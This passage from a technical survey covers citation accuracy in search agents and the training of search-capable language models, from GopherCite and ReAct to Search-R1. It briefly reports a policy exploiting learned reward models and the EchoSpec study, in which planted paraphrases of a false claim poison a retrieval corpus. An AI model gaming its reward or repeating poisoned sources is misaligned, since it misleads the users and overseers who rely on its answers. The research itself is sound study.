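Menick and colleagues tested a supervised model with best-of-16 selection on TruthfulQA. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw the claims with lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, judged only 22.4% of them true.

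Gopher without quotations and GopherCite gave answers that were both true and informative at nearly equal rates, 21.2% and 22.2%. Gopher's overall rate of true answers was higher than GopherCite's, at 31.0%, but about 10% of Gopher's answers were true and uninformative, such as refusals to comment, while GopherCite almost always tried to answer.

Raters marked two of GopherCite's answers as supported even though their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that describes the slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

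Requiring a supporting quote encourages such answers. A web page is unlikely to state that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, so there is probably no quote to support the correct answer, while the slogan can be quoted to support the false one. When a page did debunk the misconception, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite quoted it and answered correctly.

Trajectory C separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

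- **Exact.** Its quotation really appears on the page, and a program can confirm this.
- **Supported.** A sentence about Dick's years in Berkeley does not say that he was born there, so a careful rater should reject the answer.
- **True.** Now suppose that C had found a page that wrongly gives Berkeley as Dick's birthplace. Its quotation would be exact and would fully support its answer, and the answer would still be false.

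A GopherCite rater could catch the altered version of C only if they already knew where Dick was born. The instructions told raters not to look anything up and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. This made ratings faster and more consistent, but it also meant that the reward model learned nothing about which sources to trust. WebGPT's labelers did rate the trustworthiness of sources, which may be one reason WebGPT did improve on its base model on TruthfulQA, though the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

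Menick and colleagues argue that a list of trusted sources would not solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every topic. They also note that some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, GopherCite would have to quote the occupations of all of them. It can also give only one quotation per answer, which is too few for many two-hop questions. In the *Blade Runner* example, a sentence about Dick's birth in Chicago does not establish that he wrote the novel behind the film.

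### Measuring citations in research agents

Researchers have since turned the idea of a checkable citation into a standard test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes factuality (whether a claim is true) from attribution (whether the cited source supports it). According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a 2023 study established that people can judge attribution reliably. An audit that year of commercial search engines that write answers found that their citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

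The usual measures compare two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation table $C$, an entry is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support table $S$, an entry is 1 if the source supports the statement. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, define

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

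If an answer has seven citations and four are correct, its citation precision is 4/7. If ten statement-source pairs would have been correct, its citation recall is 4/10. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can get perfect precision by giving a single citation for an easily supported statement, and perfect recall by citing every source for every statement.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public systems in August 2025. Among the deep research agents, which search at length and write reports, accuracy ranged from 79.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 agent to 50.3% for Google's Gemini agent (the paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini). The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for the GPT-5 agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. A language model made these judgments, which correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.62).

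Other tests give different numbers and even different rankings. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracies between 78% and 94% on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 expert-level research tasks. On that benchmark, Perplexity's agent had clearly better citation accuracy than OpenAI's and Google's. The tests used different systems, questions and scoring rules, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

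In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) separately checked whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. They tested 14 models, and the table gives percentages for six of them.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
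| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Trajectory C would pass the first two checks and fail the third, as many of the citations in these reports did. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject may not look further. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

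More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topic relevance stayed above 92% throughout. They suspect that a model combining more pages mixes up which fact came from which page.

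Their method may exaggerate the failures. The program assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it, so a citation meant only for the last sentence can count as wrong for the others. The researchers again used a language model as the final judge and calibrated it on 50 to 100 judgments they had reviewed by hand. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that such judges often disagree about the relevance of a source that is on topic but has the facts wrong.

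An agent may have a source for a claim even when the page it cites doesn't support that claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cited sources supported most of the grounded claims in chat agents' answers. But some claims rested on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or on a search result the agent read but never cited. Others had no support in any result and may have come from the model's memory, like B's guess of Chicago.

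Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where support gets lost in three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. The cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation, a measure called citation recall. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, word-for-word extracts from a single page had errors 3.8% of the time, but the notes that another agent wrote by combining such material had errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences.

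Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's final writer the extracts instead of the notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision, the share of citations that were relevant, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors were 2 to 4 points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance. Telling the writer not to use information without citations raised recall about as much. Still, the extracts' low error rate suggests that exact quotation remains useful in systems much more complex than GopherCite, because a model can introduce a mistake each time it rewrites its evidence.

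Better citations would not correct the altered version of C, and a search agent may find the same false claim on several pages. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests this by adding paraphrased copies of a false claim to the Wikipedia collection on which Search-R1 agents train, and reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning follow these copies. An agent that counts supporting pages would be more confident in the wrong birthplace, even though every page repeats the same error.

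Evaluators have begun to check whether a claim is true separately from whether its cited source supports it. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model first checks an important claim against its cited page, then searches for other evidence if necessary. Some training signals now include citation checks, as in the judge prompts of *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026). *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) divides the judgment into layers. An early layer checks only whether each main claim cites a real, relevant document, and later ones check whether the claim goes beyond its source and whether the agent has resolved conflicts between sources soundly.

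## Prompted and self-generated search, 2022–2024

By 2022, the largest language models could learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Menick and colleagues had used this ability to produce GopherCite's first answers, and other researchers found they could also use it to make a model search. WebGPT had needed thousands of demonstrations to learn to use its browser, but the prompted systems of 2022 needed at most about twenty hand-written examples for each set of questions and no changes to the model's parameters.

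### Search from a few examples

These systems build on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show reasoning written out step by step and the model reasons the same way before it answers. Plain chain of thought draws only on the model's memory, so one invented fact can spoil every later step. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the model search between its steps of reasoning. They added the set of all possible text, $\mathcal{L}$, to the agent's set of actions, $\mathcal{A}$:

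$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

At each step the model can either take an action that returns a result, such as a search, or write a "thought". A thought returns nothing and doesn't affect the environment, but it stays in the model's context. The model can use thoughts to break up the question, note what is missing from a page or plan another query.

Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. They wrote six example trajectories by hand for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages, and found that more examples did not help. They wrote three for FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. The model could request the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia article, jump to the next sentence containing a given piece of text, or give its answer. They kept these tools weaker than an ordinary search engine to force the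 model to reason about what to look up.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Majority vote" means sampling 21 chains of thought and taking the most common answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought with majority vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
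| Majority vote, then ReAct if there is no clear majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised system | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Writing thoughts improved search by about two points on both datasets. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct did slightly worse than a model that never searched. Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories and sorted them by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the wrong answers from chain of thought and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, often a loop in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble rewording its query. Combining search with the model's memory gave the best results, but these were still far below those of the supervised systems.

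Prompting outperformed a trained agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping website. ReAct, which prompted PaLM with one example, bought a suitable product 40.0% of the time. An agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions succeeded 28.7% of the time, and human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. PaLM's pretraining presumably supplied much of what the trained agent had to learn from the task.

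Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, took the choice of when to search away from the model. In their method, IRCoT, a program searches after every sentence of reasoning and uses that sentence as the query. Their example is the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", which goes roughly as follows:

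1. The program searches with the question and finds the article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster. The article does not give the country of manufacture.
2. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, which identifies the maker as a company called Mack Rides.
3. The program searches with that sentence and finds a passage about Mack Rides, which is a German company.
4. The model writes that Mack Rides comes from Germany, and the program searches once more.
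5. The model writes that the answer is Germany. The words "answer is" end the loop.

The passage in step 3 shares almost no words with the question, so a single search would probably miss it. The loop stops after eight steps if the model has not answered, and the program keeps at most 15 paragraphs. The program then gives the model these paragraphs in a second prompt, and the model answers from them.

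With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search did on four sets of multi-step questions. Token-level F1 for the answers rose by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets but not on the fourth, probably because GPT-3 could already answer many of those questions without searching. A 3-billion-parameter model with IRCoT also beat GPT-3 with a single search, although GPT-3 is 58 times larger.

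### Training on one's own correct attempts

The smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with the ReAct prompt than with any of the three simpler prompts, because they could not learn both to reason and to act from a few examples. Yao and colleagues therefore had a prompted model generate trajectories, kept 3,000 that ended in the correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them.

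Fine-tuning reversed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter one. Training on chains of thought without searches helped much less. Yao and colleagues suggest that this teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them invented, while training on searches teaches it to find facts, a skill that carries over to new questions.

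The model is trained by behavior cloning on trajectories it generated itself. People supply only the few prompt examples and the reference answers used to choose which trajectories to keep.

*ReST meets ReAct*, by Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, presented at a 2024 workshop, turned this single round into a cycle. A ReAct-style agent generates trajectories, a language model gives feedback on them instead of a check against known answers, and the agent trains on the result before generating more. After two rounds, a model with about a hundredth of the original's parameters did comparably well on multi-step questions. Model feedback allows training on questions without reference answers, but any errors in the feedback enter the training data.

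### Keeping the calls that help predict the text

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use tools without needing questions. It started from ordinary web text and looked for places where a tool would have made the next words easier to predict. The tools included a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a calculator.

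For each tool, a person writes a few examples of text with calls inserted. Given these examples, GPT-J proposes calls at points in other texts where it finds a call likely. A program runs every proposed call and keeps it only if the result makes the following text sufficiently easier to predict. If $x$ is the text, $i$ is the position of the call $c$, and $r$ is its result, the test is

$$\min\big(L_i(\varnothing),\, L_i(c)\big) - L_i(c, r) \ge \tau, \qquad L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

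Here $L_i(z)$ is the model's error on the text after position $i$ when it is also given $z$, which can be nothing, the call alone, or the call with its result. The comparison with the call alone matters because a query's wording can reveal the answer. The weights $w$ cover only the next five tokens and fall from 1/3 to 1/15, so a call counts only if it helps predict the words immediately after it.

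Suppose the text is "Philip K. Dick was born in Chicago", and GPT-J generates a possible query for his birthplace just before the last word. If the result raises the probability of "Chicago" from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the error falls by $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 9$, or about 0.73, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 but not 1. About 61,000 texts with Wikipedia searches remained at a threshold of 1, and about 14,000 remained at a threshold of 2.

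GPT-J then trains by ordinary next-word prediction on the surviving texts, with the calls and results left in. The table shows the percentage of responses whose first 20 words contained the correct answer. Schick and colleagues turned off the question-answering tool for this test, so the model almost always used Wikipedia search.

| Model | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
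| GPT-J trained on the same texts without calls | 18.4 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
| Toolformer with all tools turned off | 18.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 |
| Toolformer | 26.3 | 17.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 29.0 | 22.6 | 65.9 |

Search brought a much smaller model close to GPT-3 on WebQuestions, but not on TriviaQA. The gain on WebQuestions depended on a rule that Schick and colleagues added at test time, which made the model start a tool call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most probable next tokens. With this rule, the model called a tool on every question. When it used only its most probable next token, it called a tool on just 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3, barely above its score without tools. On this dataset, training had taught the model how to write a call more successfully than when to make one.

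Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of whether a search was useful. One web page contained the phrase "catch this fast train to success". GPT-J searched for the phrase and got a passage about a pop single called "Fast Train", which was irrelevant but still lowered the error by 0.92. Schick and colleagues thought a little such noise might help by teaching the model not to trust every result.

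Toolformer could not have answered the *Blade Runner* question by searching, because it makes at most one call per input. The program samples and tests each call separately, so the training texts contain no examples of one search leading to another or of a failed query being reworded.

### Tags that judge the evidence

Self-RAG adds judgments of the search results to the text that the model learns to write. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the common practice of putting retrieved passages into a model's input. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to write special tags that answer four questions as it goes:

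- whether to retrieve passages now;
- whether a passage is relevant;
- whether the passage fully supports, partly supports or does not support the sentence just written;
- how useful the whole response is, from 1 to 5.

The model writes these tags itself when it answers a question, but it learned them from another model. Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 4,000 to 20,000 judgments for each kind of tag and trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of tag. It then tagged 150,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses, and a program inserted the tags and retrieved passages into the responses. Finally, Asai and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to write the tagged text by next-word prediction. They left the retrieved passages out of the training loss, as Jin and colleagues later did in reinforcement learning.

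No trajectory is filtered out during this training. The selection happens when the model answers. If it decides to retrieve, it writes one candidate sentence for each passage, and a program adds the following score to the probability of the sentence itself:

$$S = 1.0\,s_{\text{relevant}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{useful}}$$

Each $s$ is the probability the model gives to the tag's best value, divided by the total probability of all the tag's values. Suppose one candidate answers "Chicago" from a passage about Dick's birth, with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and another answers "Berkeley" from the passage about his years there, with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. Their scores are 2.05 and 1.15. The support tag serves the same purpose here as GopherCite's reward model, and an operator can make the system stricter about evidence by raising the tag's weight, without further training.

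Asai and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG with a Llama 2 model trained on the same responses without tags or passages and given retrieved passages only at test time. On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, Self-RAG answered 54.9% correctly and the Llama 2 model 48.7%. On ASQA, which calls for long answers with citations, Self-RAG had much higher citation precision (66.9% against 5.0%) and recall (67.8% against 7.5%), but its answers contained the right facts no more often (30.0% against 31.0%).

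Self-RAG learns when to search but does not write its own queries, since the retriever works from the user's input and the previous sentence. When the results are poor, the model can ignore them but cannot look elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related method, corrective RAG, that handles poor results with a fixed rule. If an evaluator judges that none of the retrieved documents is good enough, the system searches the web instead.

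### Open successors to WebGPT

Two groups with ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing set out to build open versions of WebGPT, and each reduced the human labor in a different part of the process.

*WebGLM* describes a system that replaced all three kinds of human data in WebGPT:

- **Browsing demonstrations.** The 10-billion-parameter model does not browse. A program sends the question to Google once, splits the pages into paragraphs and passes the best five to the model. To train the small network that picks the paragraphs, the team recorded which references GPT-3 used when it wrote answers. In a check of 200 questions, 90.2% of the references that GPT-3 used were relevant, compared with 68.6% of those that the untrained network had supplied.
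- **Written answers.** GPT-3 wrote 83,000 answers with citations after seeing one example. A program corrected wrong citation numbers by comparing the words of each passage with the references. It then dropped answers that overlapped too little with their references or cited them badly, which left 45,000.
- **Preference comparisons.** The team took 249,000 pairs of answers from online forums and treated the one with more thumbs-ups as better. An early version of the reward model preferred longer answers, so the team cut long answers down to the median length for their question and dropped very short ones. The finished model chooses the best of several answers.

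The team trained a smaller model once on answers that passed the overlap filter and once on unfiltered answers. Human judges scored both versions 2.738 out of 3 for correctness but rated the citations of the version trained on filtered answers slightly higher.

Judges also ranked answers to 200 of the questions that OpenAI had published with WebGPT's answers. WebGLM's answers beat human ones 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest WebGPT, 18% for a WebGPT of similar size to WebGLM, and 21% for Perplexity.ai, then a popular public search assistant. These figures, which come from WebGLM's own developers, suggest that one search and well-chosen paragraphs could replace most of WebGPT's browsing for questions of this kind. Questions that need several searches in sequence would be a harder test.

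Qin and colleagues trained WebCPM on human demonstrations containing 125,954 recorded actions, but without preference comparisons, leaving reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work. They trained separate models to choose the next action, write queries and extract passages, so that they could test each skill on its own.

Qin and colleagues also trained the model that writes the answer to ignore irrelevant evidence, which the search model sometimes collects. A program added passages from unrelated questions to the existing training examples and left the human answers unchanged. Judges found the resulting answers more relevant than those of a model trained without this noise in 43.7% of cases and less relevant in 18.0%. Qin and colleagues released their interface, data and code, so other researchers could study recorded searches for the first time.

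### The commercial products of 2023

Commercial assistants began to search the web in the same period, but their makers disclosed much less than Nakano and colleagues had. Microsoft launched a chat version of Bing in February 2023 and said it ran on an OpenAI model customized for search, which it later identified as GPT-4. Microsoft outlined how the system turned a conversation into Bing queries and based its replies on the results, but did not publish what data or reward the customization used.

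OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT the following month. The company cited WebGPT and GopherCite among the earlier work that had motivated the plugin, and said the browser could read pages but not submit forms. It did not disclose whether the model had learned to browse from demonstrations, preference comparisons or only instructions in a prompt, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reused WebGPT's training method.

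### Weaknesses of prompts and filters

Researchers disputed how well prompted search carries over to new tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on planning tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. It attributed ReAct's success there to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, worsened the results.

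This evidence does not come from search, and the IRCoT results partly contradict it. Trivedi and colleagues used examples written for one set of questions to answer questions from another, and IRCoT still beat a single search for every pair tested. But all their datasets consist of multi-step factual questions, so the examples still matched the new questions in the most important respect. When Jin and colleagues later introduced Search-R1, they criticized prompting and used Search-o1, a prompted reasoning model, as a baseline.

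Filtering a model's own attempts has a different weakness, because it can only keep what the model already does. Yao and colleagues' filter checks only the final answer, so it would keep trajectory B's careless search along with A's good one. Of the correct ReAct trajectories they read, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning. The filter also keeps nothing when every attempt at a question fails, so the hardest questions drop out of the training data. Yao and colleagues expected that more human-written examples might be the better way to improve ReAct.

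Because the filter discards failures such as trajectory C, training makes C's wrong answer less probable only indirectly, by making other answers more probable. The attempts also come from the model before training. If it found the right page once in 20 tries, the filter keeps that success and the model learns from it. But the trained model makes no new attempts unless someone repeats the whole process, as Aksitov and colleagues did twice.

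## Outcome rewards in reasoning search agents

Reinforcement learning avoids both weaknesses of filtering, because the model makes new attempts throughout training and also learns from its failures. In early 2025, several groups began using it to train large language models to search. Search-R1 (Jin et al., March 2025) uses the simplest reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

### Reasoning models without a search engine

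The training method came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known example in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, whose training is described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that was later revised, summarizes the recipe for the first version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained a model straight from pretraining with GRPO, without showing it any human-written reasoning. A program computed the reward by checking whether an answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format. During training, the model developed habits such as checking its own work, although nobody had demonstrated them.

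DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because a policy can learn to exploit them during training. It added preference rewards only in the last stage, when the model could already reason well. The finished model could not use a search engine or a calculator, which DeepSeek listed as a limitation.

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, a search engine without training it further. On a set of very hard science questions, the model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that it lacked knowledge. Their prompt lets the model write a query in the middle of its reasoning, and a program fetches the results. Long web pages tend to disrupt the reasoning, so a separate call to the same model first reads them and passes on only the relevant points.

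The table shows the percentage of questions QwQ-32B-Preview answered correctly. GPQA contains science questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that need two to four steps.

| Setup | GPQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.1 | 25.4 | 9.0 |
| One search, using the question | 58.6 | 34.2 | 10.6 |
| The model chooses its searches | 61.6 | 43.0 | 13.6 |
| The same, with condensed pages | 63.6 | 45.2 | 16.6 |

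Letting the model choose its searches helped most on HotpotQA. Condensing the pages helped less, and its two-point gain on GPQA was four of 198 questions. The gains also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, did no better on GPQA when it chose its own searches (47.0%) than with a single search (47.5%). Jin and colleagues later tried the Search-o1 prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 20.6% across seven question sets, compared with 30.4% with a single search. A small model apparently had to be trained to search.

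### What Search-R1 asks of the model

Jin and colleagues describe Search-R1 as an extension of R1-Zero to search. Under its prompt, the model must reason whenever it gets new information, can then search, and should give its answer without a detailed explanation. Jin and colleagues did not recommend reflection, searching or any problem-solving method in the prompt, because they wanted to see what reinforcement learning would produce without such hints.

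The prompt also includes the line "You can search as many times as you want", but the program stops after four actions. In the published algorithm, answering counts as an action, so a model that answers in time can search at most three times. Each search returns the top three passages from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The retriever is E5, which compares vectors that represent the meanings of the query and the passage instead of matching their words.

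One example in the Search-R1 paper asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Although it already had the answer, it also searched for McComb's location, and so used all four of its allowed actions.

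Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as self-verification, but it may have been a wasted step. The reward depends only on whether the text between the answer tags matches the reference answer, so extra searches don't lower it. They did not reward correct use of the tags, because the trained model already used them well.

Search-R1 gives two reasons for not using a learned reward model: language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining a reward model takes extra compute and adds complexity. WebGPT's labelers spent about 3,600 hours comparing answers, whereas Search-R1 needed only existing question-answering datasets.

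### A group of four attempts

Search-R1 works with either PPO or GRPO. GRPO is easier to follow by hand because its baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, a system very similar to Search-R1, write the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

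The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four attempts at the *Blade Runner* question, with "Chicago" as the only accepted answer. Three are the earlier trajectories A, B and C. The fourth, D, makes the same good searches as A but answers "Chicago, Illinois".

| Trajectory | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
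|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Chicago | 1 | +1 |
| C | Good | Berkeley | 0 | −1 |
| D | Good | Chicago, Illinois | 0 | −1 |
| B | Careless | Chicago | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. As before, B's careless search gets a positive advantage and C's good searches get a negative one. D's good searches now get a negative advantage too, because its correct answer was worded differently from the reference.

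GRPO then adjusts the policy to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The inner sum covers the $n_i$ tokens that the model wrote in attempt $i$. As in PPO, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and the clip function limits it. The last term is the usual KL penalty. Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.001$. If a token had an old probability of 0.10, the push to raise it in trajectory A stops at 0.12, and the push to lower it in trajectory C stops at 0.08.

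If all $G$ attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With the groups of five that Jin and colleagues used, this happens about 6% of the time for a question the model answers correctly half the time, but about 77% of the time for one it answers correctly 5% or 95% of the time. Rubric rewards, a later development, can still differ between such attempts.

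Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. If one of five attempts is right, its advantage is +2 and each wrong attempt's is −0.5.

### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

A standard training program computes a loss for every token in a trajectory, including those in the passages inserted from Wikipedia. Without a correction, the positive advantage of trajectory A would train the model to write a Wikipedia passage about Dick from memory, and the negative advantage of trajectory C would train it to assign a lower probability to an accurate passage.

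Retrieved-token masking corrects this by computing the loss only on the tokens the model wrote. The retrieved text still stays in the model's context and influences what it writes afterwards. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to the KL penalty too.

Masking the retrieved text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average across the seven test sets from 34.3% to 43.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 26.2% to 30.3%. Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, although the smaller model did slightly better without masking on two of the hardest sets, where it answered less than 11% of questions correctly either way. Chen and colleagues also mask the retrieved text.

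### Results on seven sets of questions

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together. They tested it on both datasets and on five others not used in training: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions that a popular search engine answered wrongly. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and all the systems that searched used the same retriever and copy of Wikipedia.

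The table gives the average exact-match percentage over the seven sets, by model size. For the two reinforcement learning rows, it shows the better result from two starting models, a base model with only pretraining and an instruction-tuned model.

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Chain of thought, no search | 1.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 |
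| One search, using the question | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| IRCoT prompt | 18.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| Search-o1 prompt | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6 | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on the retrieval baselines by an average of 41% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with the 3-billion-parameter one. These relative gains match its lead over a single search, the best retrieval baseline at both sizes, of 12.7 and 5.5 points respectively.

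The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is more informative about the value of searching, because both models were trained on the same questions with the same kind of reward. Search added 15.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, where the score rose from 20.2% to 45.7%. It was smallest on TriviaQA, where the model scored 53.9% without search and 63.8% with it.

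MuSiQue remained difficult, with a score of 19.6%. The limit of three searches could be part of the reason, since some MuSiQue questions have four steps. But Chen and colleagues trained a model of the same size on MuSiQue itself, with a loop that runs until the model finishes its text, and it reached only 22.3%. On Bamboogle, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher with the Search-o1 prompt (32.0%) than with Search-R1 training (26.4%), but the difference is only seven of the set's 125 questions.

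### Algorithms, starting models and format

Jin and colleagues used PPO for their main results. They found that GRPO learned faster but that its reward could collapse late in training, in which case they went back to an earlier checkpoint. PPO was slower because its critic needs some training before it is useful, but it stayed stable, so they recommended it.

Their paper left rewards for correct format to future work. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied them two months later in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. Their reward is 1 for a right answer in the right format and $1-\lambda$ for a right answer in the wrong format. A wrong answer earns $\lambda$ if the format is right and 0 otherwise. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and to 0.2 for the other models. The table shows average exact match over the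 same seven sets, in percent.

| Starting model | PPO | PPO with format reward | GRPO | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7 billion, base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14 billion, base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
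| 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

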